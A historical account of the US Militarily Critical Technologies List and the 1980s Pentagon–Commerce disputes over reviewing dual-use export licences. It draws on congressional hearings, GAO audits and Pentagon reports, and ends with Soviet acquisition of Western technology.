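# The Militarily Critical Technologies List and the Pentagon–Commerce fights over export licences in the 1980s

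## How the critical technologies list was made and why it grew

The Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) was the US Defense Department's catalogue of technologies whose export could significantly advance an adversary's weapons. Congress ordered it in the Export Administration Act of 1979, with the Soviet Union in mind, and expected it to be short. By 1982 the classified version was more than 700 pages long. The list was meant to guide the Commerce Department's licensing officers, but by then the department had refused to base its controls on it.

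The difficulty lay with dual-use goods, which are commercial products and know-how that also have military uses. Under American law, the State Department licensed arms, while the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods and kept a binding control list of the goods and technology it regulated. An export licence is the government's permission to ship such an item, usually to a named buyer for a named use. Most exports went out under a standing "general licence", which required no application. For the rest, the exporter had to apply for a "validated licence", which covered one specific export, as Fogleman and Viator explain in *The Critical Technologies Approach* (1990), a legal history of the list.

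Before 1949 the United States restricted exports almost only in war or national emergency, according to *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985). In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and six allies set up CoCom, an informal committee to coordinate controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. By the mid-1980s CoCom had fifteen members. It kept separate lists for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods, and its members renegotiated them in secret.

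The military reasoning behind the list dates from the early 1950s, when NATO gave up trying to match the Soviet side in troops and tanks and relied on better weapons instead. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, point out that this choice committed the alliance to denying technology to the other side, since a lead in quality gives little advantage once the adversary can buy the same technology. But under détente, a new act in 1969 encouraged trade with communist countries, and exports to the Soviet bloc, including high-technology goods, rose sharply over the following decade. Critics began to worry that these sales were eroding the United States' technological lead.

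### The Bucy Report

The idea of a critical technologies list came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, chaired the task force, and its 1976 report carries his name. The task force reasoned that a country that buys an advanced machine gets only the use of it, while one that buys the design, production method and training can make its own machines and go on to make things the seller never intended. It therefore wanted tight control over design and manufacturing know-how, the "keystone" equipment for making, inspecting and testing products, and products that came with sophisticated know-how for operating or maintaining them. The government could then relax controls on most other exports, which would benefit both government and industry.

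Bucy had held this view before the task force existed. In 1974 he told Congress that many product sales had no military significance, but that almost all sales of know-how increased the buyer's capacity to make war. After two years of deliberation, the task force reached conclusions close to what Bucy, its chairman, already believed.

Bucy's view also suited his company, Texas Instruments. Fogleman and Viator do not accuse him of bad faith, but they think he saw the company's interest and the national interest as the same thing. He had testified that "the only adequate payment for know-how is market share", and had warned that state-owned communist firms, which need not make a profit, would use American know-how to undercut American producers. The commentator R. Carrick wrote in 1978 that disputed economic views seemed to have been given "apparently respectable strategic clothing". In 1974,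 C. Lester Hogan of the rival chipmaker Fairchild had argued that people with no tie to any interested company should set the guidelines.

None of this refutes the strategic argument, since a firm guarding its processes from competitors and a state guarding them from an enemy can reason in the same way, and Bucy openly drew the parallel. The objection has more force against the makeup of the task force, whose members came from industry and government. Universities were meant to take part but did not, although the report recommended monitoring students from communist countries at leading American laboratories.

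In August 1977 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown made the report's conclusions interim policy. His memorandum defined critical technology as unpublished technical data that could contribute significantly to an adversary's military potential, to America's detriment, whether or not the buyer declared a civilian use. The Pentagon then had to decide which technologies met that definition.

### Drill bits for the Soviet Union

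An application from Dresser Industries of Dallas tested the idea in 1978. Dresser wanted to supply the Soviet Union with the technical data for a complete factory making rock bits for oil drilling, along with a computer-controlled electron beam welder used to make them. Rock bits had come off the control list in 1972, and electron beam welders without computer controls in 1973. Controls still applied to the factory's unpublished blueprints, specifications and training, and to the welder's computer control.

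Pentagon reviewers checked the application against their draft list, did not find the technology on it, and approved the application. Commerce issued the licences. After public criticism, the Pentagon asked Bucy to review the case. He found that deep-well drilling technology had potential military uses and recommended denial. The Pentagon thought the military significance too slight to justify denial and recommended suspension instead. Meanwhile, President Carter approved both licences.

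A Senate committee then investigated. It praised Bucy and criticised the Pentagon for reading "national security" too narrowly, saying officials should have asked whether the factory would help the Soviet Union produce more oil. The department had given Bucy different instructions, telling him to weigh the export's broad strategic effect as well as its military use. Fogleman and Viator note that the statute then in force did not give the Pentagon broad strategic effect as a criterion.

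Different people applying the critical technologies approach approved the same export, recommended suspending it and recommended denying it. A turnkey factory with training included is an almost pure case of exported know-how, so Bucy's rule clearly covers this form of transfer, but the rule is much less help in deciding which know-how matters. If economic strength counts as military strength, as the committee in effect assumed, then almost any useful factory poses some military risk.

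The draft list in use at the time filled less than three pages. The armed services had submitted about 800 candidate technologies, and the Pentagon had cut these to 138, choosing those whose products went into existing or planned weapons. Officials called it an initial list for study and warned that a technology could be critical even if it was not listed, which undercut the way their own reviewers had just used the list.

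### What Congress required

By early 1979 the department had a fuller version with fifteen broad categories, but Bucy was publicly complaining that industry still had nothing it could use. Reports emerged in May that Soviet military units were driving trucks from the Kama River plant, which American companies had helped to build under licences granted for civilian vehicles. Congress was due to renew the export control law that year, and in September it wrote the critical technologies approach into section 5(d) of the new Act.

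The Act gave the Secretary of Defense "primary responsibility" for the list and named the kinds of item to emphasise. There were three at first, taken almost word for word from the Bucy Report, and Congress added the last of these four in 1985:

- arrays of design and manufacturing know-how;
- keystone manufacturing, inspection and test equipment;
- goods accompanied by sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them;
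- keystone equipment that would give insight into the design and manufacture of a US military system.

An item also qualified only if the countries subject to export controls did not already possess it and its export would "permit a significant advance in a military system" of one of them. An amendment later excluded technology that those countries could in fact obtain from suppliers outside the United States. The list had to be specific enough to guide any official who decided on licences, and the first version was due by 1 October 1980.

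An entry on the MCTL gained legal force only if the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense agreed to add it to Commerce's control list. If they could not agree, the President decided under section 5(c)(2). That section did not require him to report to Congress if he overruled the Pentagon. Overly says he had to, but the provision he cites concerns individual licence applications.

Nearly everyone who discussed the list's length expected it to be short. Ruth Davis, the Pentagon official in charge of advanced technology, told a House committee that the whole procedure presumed "a small list of technologies". Representative Lester Wolff also expected the list to be "quite small". Representative Richard Ichord, who sponsored the amendment, believed that 99 out of 100 members of Congress did not understand what it involved.

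### From three pages to seven hundred

The Pentagon put $2.5 million into the project in 1979 and in December hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, to prepare a list for publication. Working groups from industry and government searched Commerce's existing control list for critical items. The Navy and the Air Force ran separate reviews, and the intelligence agencies supplied information on what foreign suppliers could offer. The Pentagon then combined the three sets of results. By then, the supporting data had passed 5,000 pages.

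The Defense Department met the October 1980 deadline by publishing only a table of contents for the list. Its seventeen headings included "computer technology", "materials technology" and "chemical technology". Exporters could learn very little from these, and the department did not exempt unlisted technical data from control.

Part of the growth came from how the institute, as contractor, defined militarily critical technology. The definition covered technology that the main adversaries lacked and that contributed to the "superior characteristics" of a military system, a significant component of one, or a related strategic product. These characteristics were performance, reliability, maintainability and cost. Fogleman and Viator point out that including cost makes any civilian technique militarily critical if an adversary lacks it and it makes some militarily related product cheaper. Better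 welding would count, and so would better stock control in a factory that supplies the army.

Another difference from the statute's wording seems to matter as much. In the Act, "significant" describes the military advance that an export would permit, but in the contractor's definition it describes the component, so a significant component could qualify however small the military advantage it provided.

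After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Pentagon officials applied controls to technology that could raise the productivity of the Soviet defence industry, a broader standard than the Act's. A revised mandate in late 1980 added process know-how for industries that support a military, including motor vehicles, chemicals, machine tools, shipbuilding and metallurgy. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under President Reagan who led the campaign for tighter controls, said in early 1982 that "the age of the technology is irrelevant", which removed another reason for taking items off the list.

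The department issued a revised list in classified form in November 1981. By 1982 it had over 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of supporting documentation. Exporters had to plan using a much shorter unclassified edition, which had 243 pages in 1986. One congressman told a 1983 hearing that the list reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers. David Wilson, who co-chaired a joint Pentagon and university working group on export controls, called it "a catalog of all technologies in the country today".

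The list also had few checks on its growth. Congress had wanted tighter control of a few technologies in exchange for looser control of the rest, but different departments were responsible for each. The Pentagon wrote the critical list and lost nothing by adding an entry. Controls had to be relaxed on Commerce's control list, where removing an item required a separate decision. *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a Pentagon contractor's report by Van Atta and colleagues from about 1981, sets out plans to extend the MCTL's reach by building it into licence reviews, US regulations and CoCom negotiations.

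Controls did loosen somewhat early on. Ichord claimed in 1979 that merely considering the critical technologies approach had taken 162 commodities off the control lists. But Fogleman and Viator conclude that the finished MCTL added a new, wider layer of controls to the old ones. It is harder to establish how far the list's growth changed licensing decisions. The MCTL did not bind Commerce. Fogleman and Viator say Pentagon officials used it as grounds for opposing licences, as part of a larger dispute over who should review them, but their evidence is a private conversation one of them had with such officials.

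### Know-how in the universities

A policy aimed at know-how was always likely to affect people whose work involves sharing it. Commerce's rules counted a conversation with a foreigner about controlled technical data as an export, even if it took place inside the United States. In 1980 the State Department told the American Vacuum Society to withdraw its invitations to Chinese scientists for a conference in Santa Barbara on bubble memories, a type of computer storage. The scientists arrived anyway, learned that they were no longer invited, and then got in late after signing a pledge not to pass on unpublished information.

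In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote a joint letter protesting against the Pentagon's restrictions on university work in its programme for very fast integrated circuits. The restrictions came from the arms export rules, not the MCTL, whose contractor had excluded scientific research from its definition of technology. This made little practical difference to the scientists, because they could not see the list's classified entries and faced prison or heavy fines for a mistake.

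In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, examined the classified evidence and found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for "very little" of the loss of technology to the Soviet Union. The panel recommended cutting the MCTL drastically. The list remained long, but the government made a partial concession on research. A presidential directive of September 1985 barred federal agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research that they funded, except where a statute required it.

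### Out of date and out of use

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1982 that Commerce, State and private industry all found the MCTL too unspecific for daily licensing work. GAO heard the same complaint for its 2006 report, *Defense Technologies*, which found that export control officials, including those at the Pentagon's own licensing office, did not use the list to decide on applications. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to rely on it. Nine of the list's twenty sections had not been updated since that year, although the target was an update every four years, and the electronics section still included microprocessors at performance levels that Commerce no longer controlled.

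The way the Pentagon maintained the list explains much of its growth. The programme had about $2 million a year and depended on volunteer experts, who often had more pressing work. Nobody had settled what "militarily critical" meant, so each working group decided for itself, and some left it to individual members. Twenty Pentagon bodies were supposed to check the results. Of the nineteen that GAO interviewed, eight said they lacked the expertise to do so, and five received the drafts but never commented. Programme officials counted silence after thirty days as agreement and took the shortage of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

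The department responded by doubling the budget to $4 million in fiscal 2007, updating every section at least once and, in 2008, setting a new target of an update every two years. But in 2011 it cut funding to about $1.5 million, stopped the updates and disbanded the working groups, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). Officials had taken the public version off the internet that March because its contents were too old to rely on.

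Commerce and State told GAO that the suspension had not impeded their licensing work. The Pentagon's licensing office preferred to ask its fifty or so engineers and their contacts, who could keep up with fast-moving technology better than a printed reference could. The list's remaining users were not licensing exports. Weapons programmes consulted it when deciding which components to protect against reverse engineering, and the Defense Security Service used it to classify the technologies that foreign spies were after, for which the broad descriptions were enough.

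Licensing needs exact thresholds, but publishing them also shows an adversary what to look for. A list vague enough to publish gives exporters about as much guidance as the seventeen headings of 1980 did. Commerce officials thought a version useful for licensing might have to be partly secret, and the officials who protect weapons against tampering thought the same about a version for their own work. More money might not have solved this problem. GAO reports that the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 requires the Pentagon to keep a new list of critical programmes, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas.

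## What the Pentagon and Commerce each wanted

Commerce could disregard the MCTL, so the Pentagon's influence over exports rested mainly on its right to review individual licence applications. Section 10(g) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the Secretary of Defense that right for exports to "any country to which exports are controlled for national security purposes". If he judged that an export would add significantly to such a country's military strength, he could ask the President to stop it. Commerce then had to withhold the licence until the President's time to decide ran out, and if the President overruled the Secretary, he had to send Congress a statement of his decision.

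The Act did not say which countries the phrase covered. Read literally, it covered nearly all of them, because sensitive goods needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Until 1981 both departments took it to mean communist countries, which the Act elsewhere called "controlled countries". That year the Pentagon claimed the right to review exports to countries outside the communist bloc, officially called "free-world destinations". It wanted to check for the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported item is passed on to a forbidden buyer or country. Commerce replied that section 10(g) applied only to exports to the Soviet bloc.

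According to Sawchak's *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing* (1988), the history of the clause favoured Commerce. When Congress first gave the Pentagon a right of review in 1974, it limited that right to communist countries. The 1979 Act dropped the limiting words, but the Senate committee behind the bill reported that it intended no change of substance, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense had written that his department was satisfied with the authority it already had. The wording favoured the Pentagon, because Congress had used two different phrases in one Act, and lawyers usually presume that different phrases have different meanings.

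### The Pentagon's case

Richard Perle argued that NATO relied on better weapons to offset larger Soviet forces, so anything that eroded its technological lead would force it to spend more on defence. He told a Senate hearing in 1987 that the trade benefits of looser controls were "minuscule in relation to the investment in defense that they force upon us".

Besides stopping sales to Moscow, the Pentagon wanted to watch sales to places such as Vienna and Singapore. Stephen Bryen, Perle's deputy for trade security, explained why in a debate with Senator John Heinz, published as Heinz and Bryen (1987), *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*. Bryen argued that once the United States tightened its controls on direct sales, Soviet buyers began to work through neutral countries, and when those countries cracked down, through members of CoCom itself. Among those members, Norway had only six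 licensing officials and Japan ten. In one case, a German dealer bought millions of dollars' worth of American graphics workstations, supposedly for use at his business address, which was his apartment. He sent them on towards the Soviet Union described as burglar alarms.

If Soviet buyers behaved like this, checking only exports openly addressed to the Soviet bloc would miss most of the goods going there. This was the Pentagon's best argument, and even people who thought the control list was far too long could accept it.

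Some of the evidence was secret. Bryen said an agent inside the Soviet Union had revealed the scale of its technology collection. Perle (2002) wrote that the administration could not fully justify its "draconian measures" in public without endangering the agent, whom the Soviet authorities eventually discovered and executed. He also reported that former Soviet defence officials all now said American technology had been very important to them. Perle was defending his own policy, but the need for secrecy helps explain why the Pentagon asked for so much trust.

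The Pentagon's allies also doubted that Commerce could control the exports it was supposed to promote. Theodore Thau, a former senior official in Commerce's licensing office, told a Senate committee in 1983 that the conflict of interest was so pervasive that the department could not do the job properly. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985), which quotes him, adds that the Commerce branch in charge of controls devoted up to 90 per cent of its resources to trade promotion.

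A case from November 1983 seemed to support Thau. Commerce had licensed the export of a powerful Digital Equipment Corporation VAX computer to a South African company already suspected of diverting American technology. American and West German customs agents seized the computer on its way to Moscow. Agres (1985), in *Technology protection stirs inter-agency war*, reports that a senior Defense official then accused Commerce of persistently refusing to consult the Pentagon in such cases, and said the Pentagon would ask for full control of licensing.

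Perle presented his department as the only participant in the process free of pressure from business and foreign governments. That was largely true, but it also meant that the Pentagon bore none of the commercial cost when it recommended refusing a licence. Critics of either department could therefore attribute its judgements to its incentives. Letterman's 1986 guide for lawyers, *United States Regulation of High-Technology Exports*, describes the two departments disparaging each other's intentions and abilities before Congress and the President.

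### Commerce's case

Commerce officials complained first of delay. William Archey, an assistant secretary, told a House subcommittee in October 1985 that Pentagon review added an average of twenty days to a free-world application. He said the Pentagon had persuaded Commerce to refuse only one such application and was compensating by demanding onerous conditions on the licences it could not block. The following spring, his successor, Paul Freedenberg, put the average delay at fourteen days.

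Outright refusals were rare. The government approved 102,347 licences in 1985 and denied 813, according to GAO's *Export Licensing* (1986). Supporters of controls took figures like these as proof that exporters were exaggerating. Lichenstein calculates in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (1987) that the exports refused on national security grounds in 1984 came to less than 0.03 per cent of the total. But these figures leave out the sales lost when customers gave up waiting and bought elsewhere, which exporters complained about most.

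Commerce also thought the Pentagon's review duplicated its own. Its enforcement office already kept a list of about 5,000 suspicious names, plus about 900 more from classified sources, and the Pentagon was building its own list. Neither department routinely showed its list to the other. Representative Don Bonker, a Democrat from Washington state who chaired the House trade subcommittee, said its hearings had found only one case, among 30,000 applications over more than two years, in which the Pentagon supplied information that Commerce could not have got otherwise. Most witnesses at those hearings wanted less Pentagon review, so his count is better evidence of what exporters and Commerce believed than of what the reviewers had found.

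Commerce said the Pentagon's objections were often too vague to act on. Under Secretary Bruce Smart complained to GAO in 1986 that the Pentagon had "rarely been sufficiently specific" and that withholding relevant facts from the licensing authority "jeopardizes rather than enhances national security". Bryen answered that many Commerce staff lacked the clearances to see the intelligence.

Another argument concerned foreign availability, meaning that a buyer could get a comparable item from a supplier outside American control. Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, made this argument more fully than Commerce's own officials did. He said anyone could buy an IBM AT personal computer at the Sears store in Belgium, or a Japanese NEC machine that was just as good. Private companies paid for 70 per cent of American high-technology research out of their profits, so a policy that reduced their sales abroad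 could do more harm to the country's technological lead than a slow leak of products would. This made the dispute about how to protect national security, with trade as one of the means.

Bryen's partial answer was that Soviet engineers wanted particular American models because they already had software for the VAX and were trying to copy American weapons, so a Japanese computer of equal power was worth less to them. But when Heinz once asked him to name any technology in the disputed middle range that was not widely available elsewhere in CoCom, Bryen replied that he would have to look into it. He was more at ease with the general principle. He told Heinz that "my list is the Soviet list", and that if the Soviet military wanted something enough to steal it, he would try to stop it.

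A rule like that has no natural limit, because Soviet collectors could always want something else. Heinz wanted to set a level of technology below which trade with allies would be free, except for a few critical items. Bryen predicted that the exceptions would multiply until everything was controlled again. Given how the MCTL had grown, he may have been right, but the risk that a short list will grow is an odd reason to start with a long one.

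Both sides could use some of the same evidence. Lionel Olmer, Under Secretary of Commerce for international trade, told senators that the American control system was "100 times more elaborate" than any other country's. The Heritage Foundation quoted him to show that Washington could not rely on its allies' controls. An American exporter competing with Japanese firms could have quoted him to argue that the controls put it at a disadvantage.

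By early 1985 the departments were accusing each other in the newspapers of helping the Soviet Union. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige charged that the Pentagon was "tolerating a massive giveaway program" by releasing thousands of its technical reports to the public, some on space and nuclear weapons. Archey read Agres the catalogue entry for an Army study on strengthening armour plate, and contrasted it with the fuss the Pentagon had made over Dresser's drill bits. Bryen replied that most of the reports dated from before 1981, when his side began to deal with the problem.

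### A separate licensing agency

Some senators wanted to take licensing away from Commerce without giving it to the Pentagon. In February 1983 Jake Garn, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, introduced a bill to create an independent Office of Strategic Trade. Eighteen senators joined him, including the Democrats William Proxmire and Sam Nunn. The office's director would have sat on the National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and defence policy.

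The Heritage Foundation argued that such an agency would be independent of every department and would attract better staff, as the Office of the US Trade Representative had. Opponents feared that the Pentagon would dominate it. Heritage thought this unlikely, because most of the first employees would come from Commerce and any lingering loyalties would be to that department. A new agency would at least have removed the conflict of interest that Thau described. It would still have had to decide how much risk of diversion to accept for the sake of trade, and its sponsors agreed on that no more than anyone else did.

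In May 1983 the Banking Committee merged the bill with three others, according to its report in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration* file. The law Congress passed in 1985 gave Commerce an Under Secretary for Export Administration rather than creating a separate agency. The new post was meant to take export controls away from the officials who promoted trade. Baldrige opposed even this and obtained a year's delay, and Freedenberg became acting Under Secretary only in October 1987.

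### The 1981 understanding and the 1985 directive

The two departments had reached a first truce in September 1981. Under an interagency understanding, Commerce began sending the Pentagon applications to export advanced computer-related goods to most free-world destinations. Whether it sent an application depended on the item's technical characteristics and the type of buyer. Neither department gave up its interpretation of section 10(g).

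President Reagan endorsed the arrangement in March 1984 and extended it "in principle" to distribution licences, which let an exporter make many shipments to approved foreign distributors. According to Heritage, Commerce resisted and the change never took effect.

Meanwhile, the Act had expired in September 1983, and short extensions and emergency orders kept the controls in force while Congress argued. Garn's renewal bill, which the Senate passed in March 1984, would have explicitly allowed the Pentagon to review free-world exports. The House refused to give the Pentagon what members called a "veto", and a separate dispute over bank loans to South Africa made agreement harder. The administration also opposed Garn's clause. It argued that section 10(g) already allowed the reviews and that Congress should not tell the President how to divide work among his departments.

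On 4 January 1985 the President settled the immediate question with a classified directive. It gave the Pentagon review of applications in eight product groups, among them computers, software, integrated circuits and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, for fifteen countries:

- the European neutrals Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, with Liechtenstein, and Spain, which had not yet joined CoCom;
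- Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and India;
- Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa.

The departments could agree to swap one country or product group for another, but the totals stayed at fifteen countries and eight product groups. None of the fifteen countries was a CoCom member.

Commerce sent the details of each application to the Pentagon electronically. The Pentagon had seven days to pick out those it wanted to examine, then fifteen working days after the documents arrived to recommend approval, conditions or denial. It had to state any objection "with specificity". If the departments disagreed, the case could go to a Technology Transfer Steering Group of officials from Commerce, Defense and the National Security Council, and from there to the President.

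The directive did not define "specificity". Commerce took it to mean adverse facts about the particular buyer or sale, and issued the licence when it thought an objection was too general. Bryen argued that some general facts were reason enough to object. In October 1985 he wrote that the Pentagon would oppose any licence for two destinations if a distributor planned to resell the goods to unnamed customers. He complained that Commerce's overrides violated "the spirit and intent" of the directive.

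The Pentagon could formally appeal, but the steering group met only once in 1985. Bryen explained that his office often did not know which licences were in dispute. Commerce did not routinely warn the Pentagon of its overrides until January 1986. Until then, the Pentagon might learn of a disagreement only after the exporter had the licence, when an appeal was of little use.

The Pentagon could now regularly review sensitive trade with the fifteen countries while exporters waited. The delay gave it leverage, since an exporter anxious to ship might accept a smaller or less advanced order to end the dispute. Commerce still issued the licences, and in practice it also judged whether the Pentagon's objections were good enough.

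### A new office and a new law

To do the work, the Pentagon formed the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) on 10 May 1985, with Bryen as director. DTSA's computers checked each application against lists of suspect buyers and of countries with weak controls. They also checked how advanced the goods were and whether the buyer's address was a post office box. From July they compared buyers with commercial reports on about 20,000 foreign firms. By mid-February 1986, a year after the first cases arrived, the Pentagon had processed 15,478 of them. Because a permanent office now reviewed free-world trade every day, it was much harder to take that role away from the Pentagon.

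The Export Administration Amendments Act, which Reagan signed on 12 July, gave this office a statutory basis by calling for a national security control office in the Pentagon. In other respects the Act loosened controls. Lichenstein, who regretted the change, says it cut the time limits for reviewing applications by a third. An exporter selling to a CoCom country could assume approval if Commerce did not respond within thirty days, and some goods below the state of the art could go to those countries without review. Applicants also gained the right to answer a negative recommendation.

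Together, the directive and the Act made trade easier within CoCom and brought closer scrutiny to neutral countries and trading hubs outside it. This was a reasonable compromise if CoCom members could police their own exports, which Bryen doubted.

Congress left section 10(g) unchanged. The negotiators explained that the President's action had removed the need for the Senate's amendment. Both sides claimed victory. Garn said the Act preserved the Pentagon's authority to review free-world exports, while Representative Ed Zschau, a California Republican, said such reviews would now be illegal. Bonker urged exporters to sue the government but found no company willing to do so.

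Sawchak thinks the directive would probably have survived a challenge. American courts allow the President some room to act where Congress has neither approved nor forbidden a measure, and Congress knew about the directive when it passed the 1985 Act.

### Soviet-owned firms in the West

The departments next fought over Soviet-owned companies based in Western Europe and non-communist Asia. The government licensed as many as 500 shipments a year to these companies and had treated them like any other Western buyer. In January 1986 it put them in a separate category and let the Pentagon review licences for shipments to them, according to Lachica and Carrington (1987), in *Pentagon Faults Commerce for Licensing Shipments to Communist-Backed Firms*. Early in 1987 Commerce decided to drop that review. The Pentagon protested, the National Security Council sided with it, and the review was restored.

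The dispute mattered beyond the 500 shipments because, if Soviet-owned buyers counted as Soviet, the Pentagon could claim a say over sales in Hamburg even under Commerce's narrow reading of section 10(g).

The quarrel became public in September 1987 over Transnautic, a Hamburg shipping company in which the Soviet state held 51 per cent. The Pentagon accused Commerce of a "lapse of responsibility" for licensing 49 shipments of IBM computers and parts to the company, and for approving a Hitachi computer without consulting the Pentagon. Commerce called this a "tempest in a teapot". It said that the Pentagon had itself approved at least 23 of the shipments, and that a rule change three days after the Hitachi approval meant the computer no longer needed a licence. A Pentagon spokeswoman conceded that nobody had yet found evidence of a security threat.

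Sawchak's account of the case reflects badly on both departments. In September 1986 IBM's German subsidiary applied to sell Transnautic a mainframe based on five-year-old technology. The Pentagon objected, and by the time Commerce granted the licence in June 1987, without telling the Pentagon, Transnautic had ordered the Japanese machine. Commerce had been warning about such lost sales. But Commerce had approved the Japanese machine without noticing that the buyer was Soviet-owned, the kind of mistake the Pentagon wanted a second review to catch.

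Congress was then working on a trade bill, and Lachica and Carrington thought the Pentagon was using Transnautic to influence it. The House version would have replaced the disputed phrase in section 10(g) with "controlled country", ending any statutory claim the Pentagon had to review exports to free-world countries. Much of the debate on export controls shifted to Toshiba and Kongsberg's illegal sale of submarine-quieting machinery, which had come to light that year. The House eventually dropped its wording in return for a promise to phase out controls that only the United States imposed.

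The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988 therefore left the phrase unchanged, "without prejudice to different interpretations", and required the two departments to study whether their double review was redundant. It also repealed the duty to report to Congress, so a President could overrule the Secretary of Defense without having to explain why.

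## What the evidence showed about the dispute

GAO examined how the double review worked two years before Congress asked for a study of it. Its auditors compared the Pentagon's advice with what Commerce then did on the 671 applications that the Pentagon reviewed between 1 and 12 April 1985, soon after the President's directive took effect. They published the results in September 1986.

| Pentagon's advice | Applications | Commerce approved | Commerce denied | Commerce returned | Pending at end of 1985 |
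|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 611 | 482 | 7 | 118 | 4 |
| Deny | 60 | 39 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

Commerce usually returned an application because the paperwork was incomplete, so the returns are poor evidence of either department's judgement. The approvals and refusals are more useful. Commerce approved 39 of the 60 sales that the Pentagon opposed. Its review also caught problems with seven sales that the Pentagon had cleared, and it refused them. Five of those seven were refused after American embassy staff checked on the buyer. One supposed customer for $6 million worth of personal computers and related equipment denied having bought them.

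### What the Pentagon knew about the buyers

The Pentagon doubted the buyer in 24 of the 60 cases. For 16 of these it relied on reports from Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that sells information about businesses. In nine, the Pentagon was concerned because the buyer did much of its business with China. Commerce did not think this was enough to refuse a licence, but could not consider it at the time because the Pentagon said only that the information on end use was inadequate. In two other cases the Pentagon knew that the Customs Service was investigating the buyer but did not tell Commerce. A Commerce enforcement official told GAO that when the two departments' staff asked Customs about such investigations, Customs typically had no significant concern.

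Commerce mishandled one Pentagon warning about a buyer. In late March 1985 it received an application to ship more than $1 million worth of computers to a buyer in Asia, for resale there. On 15 April Dun & Bradstreet told the Pentagon that the buyer did not exist at the address given. The import certificate had the same address, so the exporter had probably not miscopied it. The Pentagon recommended refusal on 29 April, saying that the buyer appeared not to exist, but did not send Commerce the Dun & Bradstreet report. Commerce considered the objection too vague, made no attempt to check it, and issued the licence on 30 May. Intelligence agencies later found adverse information about the buyer, but by December they had not allowed Commerce to add the buyer's name to its list of suspects.

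If saying that the buyer did not exist was not specific enough for Commerce, it is hard to see what would have been, and a query to the embassy might have settled the matter. The Pentagon had a document that would have made its case but did not share it. Commerce refused only one of the 24 cases outright, because the buyer was already on Commerce's own list. In that case too, the Pentagon had a report that the buyer was not at its stated address and did not pass it on.

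Another 31 objections concerned the use of the goods, and 27 of these were about resale to customers whom the licensing officials could not identify. Commerce approved 19 of the 27. Its rules allowed a buyer to resell within the country of destination unless Commerce specifically prohibited it. The Pentagon thought that if a licence named only a distributor, the government would not know where the goods would end up. Researching individual distributors could not resolve this disagreement about policy.

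Commerce partly accepted the Pentagon's view. In May 1985 it told its staff to restrict such sales in four product categories, and by March 1986 the departments had agreed in principle on three levels of control. Distributors would have to name their customers for the most sensitive goods and keep special records for less sensitive ones, while the least sensitive would need neither. The Pentagon's review changed so few individual decisions that any measurable effect it had in this period was probably on this rule.

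Bryen objected that GAO had studied his office too early, because the full team was not in place until 15 August 1985. GAO answered that it had also checked applications from May, June and July, and found that the Pentagon opposed about 7 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent in April. In one week of November, 31 of the Pentagon's 38 objections still concerned resale. Bryen also cited an unspecified number of cases outside the sample in which Commerce had overridden the Pentagon's concerns and then had to rescind the licences after indictments.

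Commerce accepted the findings and wanted GAO to say more plainly that they undermined the case for Pentagon review of free-world sales. GAO would say only that if the departments came to agree on most applications, it would be reasonable to ask whether both needed to review them.

Neither department could prove its case from these numbers, because the auditors did not trace the goods. All 39 sales that went ahead over the Pentagon's objections may have been harmless, or goods from several may have ended up in Moscow. How often the departments agreed is also an ambiguous measure of the second review's value, since a reviewer who always agrees adds nothing and one who disagrees may add nothing if the objections are wrong. Bryen replied, correctly, that the quality of the review mattered, but the only evidence of quality he offered was the indictments.

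### How much the Soviet Union gained

The case for tighter controls depended on how much Western technology was reaching Soviet weapons. In April 1982 the CIA published a paper on the subject, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The paper described several thousand Soviet intelligence officers collecting technology abroad, helped by East European services and by dummy companies that bought microelectronics equipment and reshipped it. According to the CIA, legal purchases mainly strengthened Soviet industry over the long run, while espionage and illegal trade had the most direct effect on weapons.

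Much of the detail behind the government's claims came from the "Farewell" documents. Farewell was the French code name for Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave French intelligence thousands of pages of Soviet records in 1981 and 1982. The records were valuable because they showed what Soviet officials told one another about their successes.

In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense released a fuller paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. It focused on the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which collected requests from weapons designers and assigned them to the intelligence services and other agencies. Between 1976 and 1980 they fully met more than 3,500 requests. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved Soviet designers about five years, by their own estimate, and $55 million in research costs. The paper called this one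 of the most successful uses of Western technology ever.

The Pentagon acknowledged in its paper that Soviet managers had reasons to exaggerate such savings, but still considered the totals conservative. A 1982 press report, *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, described broad agreement that the Soviet effort was massive and continuing debate about how much harm it did.

Export licensing could deal with only part of the problem. The Pentagon's paper described two programmes. In the first, the commission sought documents and single samples, which the paper treated as mainly a matter for counterintelligence. Licensing could not control the transfer of secret radar documents, for example. It might obstruct the second programme, which diverted production equipment through trade and had brought in more than 2,500 pieces of microelectronics manufacturing equipment over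 about a decade.

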